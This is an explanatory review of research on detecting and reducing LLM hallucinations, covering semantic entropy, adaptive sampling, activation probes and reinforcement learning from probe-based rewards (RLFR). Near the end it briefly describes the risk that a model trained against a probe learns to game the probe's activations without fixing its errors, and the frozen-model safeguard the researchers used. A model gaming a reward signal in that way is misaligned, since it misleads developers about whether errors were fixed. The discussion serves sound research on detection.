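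*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses this limit to estimate entropy from fewer samples. The estimator averages the entropy over all the ways the probability could be spread over meanings, excluding those that violate the limit and giving more weight to those that fit the samples so far. It also computes the variance of the entropy across these possibilities, and stops sampling when the variance is low enough. The method detected hallucinations as well as the usual one with 53% as many samples, or about five instead of ten. An earlier version of the paper gives 59%.

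The saving depends on access to token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. The correction by McCabe and colleagues needs only the text of the answers.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to find different meanings faster. The program identifies the words that matter most to an answer's meaning, replaces one with another word to which the model gave a high probability, and has the model continue from there. It gives the resulting answers less weight if the model would rarely have written the replacement. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B with an average of two or five samples per question.

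| Dataset | Semantic entropy, 2 samples | Adaptive method, 2 samples | Semantic entropy, 5 samples | Adaptive method, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

With two samples, the adaptive method did almost as well as ordinary semantic entropy did with five. Sun and colleagues report that it generally needs about half as many samples as the ordinary method when only a few samples can be drawn. At five samples, its lead was smaller.

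These AUROCs are probably higher than a user would see. Sun and colleagues drew three answers to each question and counted the question as a hallucination if any of the three was wrong. By this definition, a model whose answers are right 70% of the time hallucinates on 66% of questions. The definition favours detectors that measure how much answers vary, including ordinary semantic entropy.

The number of samples an adaptive method saves also depends on the questions. Many questions on CoQA, where the model can read the answer in a passage, needed only one or two samples, while most on SimpleQA used nearly the maximum allowed. An adaptive method will also tend to stop early on a self-consistent error, since the first few samples already agree.

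### Predicting entropy from a single answer

A probe can remove the need for any extra samples. Kossen and colleagues train a semantic entropy probe to predict from the model's activations whether ten samples would disagree.

1. The model answers a training question once at temperature zero, and the program stores its activations at one layer and one token.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and the program computes the semantic entropy.
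3. A threshold divides the training questions into high and low entropy.
4. A simple linear classifier learns to predict the group from the stored activations.

The developer still has to generate ten samples per question, but only for the training questions. After training, the probe uses activations that the model already computes. It can make its prediction from the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. Training requires no reference answers, because the labels are based on how much the model's sampled answers disagree with each other.

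Kossen and colleagues checked that the probe responds to uncertainty, not just to the type of question. When they gave Llama 2 7B the passages that accompany the questions in TriviaQA, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

They also compared the semantic entropy probe with an accuracy probe, which learns from answers labelled right or wrong. On familiar datasets, the two probes detected wrong answers about equally well. On a dataset that neither was trained on, the semantic entropy probe's AUROC was higher by 0.08 to 0.11 for short answers and by 0.02 to 0.06 for one-sentence answers. An accuracy probe may learn which subjects the model is bad at, which doesn't help when the subjects change.

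On new datasets, however, the probe did not match full sampling. It should also miss the same errors that entropy misses, because a question that the model consistently gets wrong in the same way is labeled "low entropy" in training. An accuracy probe might at least learn that such an answer is wrong.

### Probes for long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token while the model writes. To label the training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to check each name, date, citation and similar item in long answers. On detailed factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also trained a small set of extra weights inside the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy adapted to long text reached 0.71. The probes' advantage was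 less consistent on short questions. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the linear probe scored 0.92 and semantic entropy 0.91.

The labels are expensive and contain errors. In a sample of 50 labels, a human annotator agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling program found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the items they had not changed.

Developers may be able to reuse these labels across models. A probe on Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers by Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own. Labels for short answers are cheap, but probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples did not close the gap.

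When set to flag 10% of correct items, the best probes caught about 70% of the false ones. In an answer with 50 true claims and 15 false ones, such a probe would catch ten or eleven of the false claims, miss four or five, and wrongly flag five true ones. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model mid-answer and have it abstain. Reducing hallucination meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the right answers, and they do not consider the method ready for practical use.

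### Using probes as the reward

A probe that takes almost no compute to run could also replace the expensive checker during reinforcement learning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Features as Rewards*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They used their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to train Google's Gemma 3 12B on prompts that ask for long answers with as many specific details as possible.

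1. A localisation probe reads the model's activations and marks where each factual claim begins and ends.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. The program acts on claims that score at least 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, the model sees the flagged claim and chooses to keep, retract or correct it. It then writes a short continuation that carries out the choice.
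4. A reward probe scores the continuation. There is one probe for corrections and another for retractions, and the original Gemma also checks that the text is readable and specific.
5. The model makes 32 attempts for each flagged claim, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The maximum reward for a retraction is about two-thirds of that for a correction, because retractions are easier and less useful. In one answer, the model stated that in 2005 the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business, then added that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in that year and that the user should check. The Commission actually blocked the merger in 2019, so this counted as a good retraction. A correction would have had to give the right year.

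The probes remain in use after training. When they flag a claim, the program inserts the model's correction or retraction right after it, and the model continues writing from there. For the best results, the program draws 32 versions of each insertion, finds the most common choice among them (keep, retract or correct), and uses the reward probe to pick the best version of that choice.

The reward probes extracted information that the model could not express as well in words. When Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose among 256 attempts by the untrained model, 34% of the errors caught were successfully corrected or retracted. When they used Gemma's own ratings of its attempts, on a scale from 1 to 10, the figure was 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on such ratings made the model hallucinate more.

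### Where the 58% reduction comes from

With 32 versions of each insertion, RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58%. In the detailed results, averaged over three runs, the number of false claims per answer fell.

| Setting | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with insertions in the text | 9.6 | 45% |
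| The same, not counting false claims that the insertions resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

Only 10 of the 58 percentage points come from the trained model writing by itself. Another 35 appear when the program inserts corrections into the text, apparently because the model becomes more careful after reading them. The model also makes fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64. The last 13 points come from the corrections and retractions. In these cases, the reader still sees the false claim, followed by a sentence that withdraws or corrects it.

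The monitoring would help even without reinforcement learning. With the same probes and insertions, the untrained Gemma made about 31% fewer false claims. A model trained to imitate the graded examples reached a 39% reduction in a single run, but without insertions it made as many false claims as before. Reinforcement learning therefore added a good deal to both monitoring and imitation.

Drawing 32 versions of each insertion instead of one added only one or two percentage points to the reduction, which the detailed results imply is about 57% with one version. The program flags roughly six claims per answer, and an insertion averaged about 180 tokens during training, so 32 versions of each come to about 35,000 tokens. That is about ten times the length of the answer, as much extra text relative to the answer as semantic entropy needs for a short question.

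During generation, the probes caught 56% of the false claims, and about 15% of their warnings were false alarms. The model corrected 22% of the errors they caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

In practice, training also removed one of the model's three choices, keeping a flagged claim. The untrained Gemma kept about 38% of the true claims that the probe had flagged by mistake. With 32 versions, the trained model kept none of them, because keeping a claim always earned zero reward. As a result, about one true claim per answer is withdrawn or changed, and the 58% figure is already net of these.

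A wrong retraction can spoil the rest of an answer. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court case, the model first corrected a detail and later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. About 3% of answers broke down in this way.

### What the 90-fold saving leaves out

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as the judge would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone for the first 300 training steps, since each step needs 32,768 rewards and Google charged $35 per thousand searches. The probes cost $3,818, about 90 times less, for 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 an hour each.

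But the probes first had to be trained on Gemini's labels. Gemini extracted about five million claims from 77,000 answers and checked them on the web in batches of ten, running each batch twice. It also graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. If each request incurred one search fee, checking the claims would cost about $35,000 and the grading about $23,000.

A developer who used Gemini as the judge would still need the first set of labels to find suspect claims. On these assumptions, a first run would cost about $62,000 with reward probes and $379,000 with Gemini, a saving of about six-fold. A second run on the same model and task could reuse the probes and get the full 90-fold saving. Reward probes still depend on labels, as other supervision does, but they produce more rewards from each label.

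RLFR thus gets more training out of the same set of checked facts, but it still needs a checker. The checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also a stronger model than Gemma 3 12B, and a company training its most capable model may have no stronger one to use. Web search reduces this problem, since a checker that can read the right page needs less knowledge of its own. Obeso and colleagues found a related difficulty with probes, which worked less well on answers from larger models. They suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to tell whether a larger one's claim is true.

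The evidence for scalability also comes from one model and one kind of task. All the prompts in the main test ask for dense factual detail, which makes the model more likely to make things up, so the reduction in hallucination could be quite different for a short question or a request for advice. The trained model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its largest drop was from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. These tests show that training did little damage to the model's other abilities, but they do not measure whether it hallucinates less on other tasks. Gemini also graded the final results with the same instructions used to produce the training labels, so its consistent errors would not show up. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand for such errors.

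Training against a probe may also make the probe less reliable, as with any imperfect score. A model could learn to produce activations that the probe scores highly without fixing the error. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the activations of the original, frozen Gemma as it processed each correction, so the trained model could influence its score only through the words it wrote. They never used the two monitoring probes as a reward.

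This seems to have worked for the 360 steps of training. With no insertions in the text and one version per claim, the share of caught errors that the model corrected or properly retracted rose from 17% to 52%. Gemini graded these results with web search, so the model had not just learned to score well on the probes. After training, the reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they ran on the original model's activations or the trained model's. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could change this. The probe's own scores would not reveal such a change, so a developer would have to keep buying some new labels from a checker that can search.
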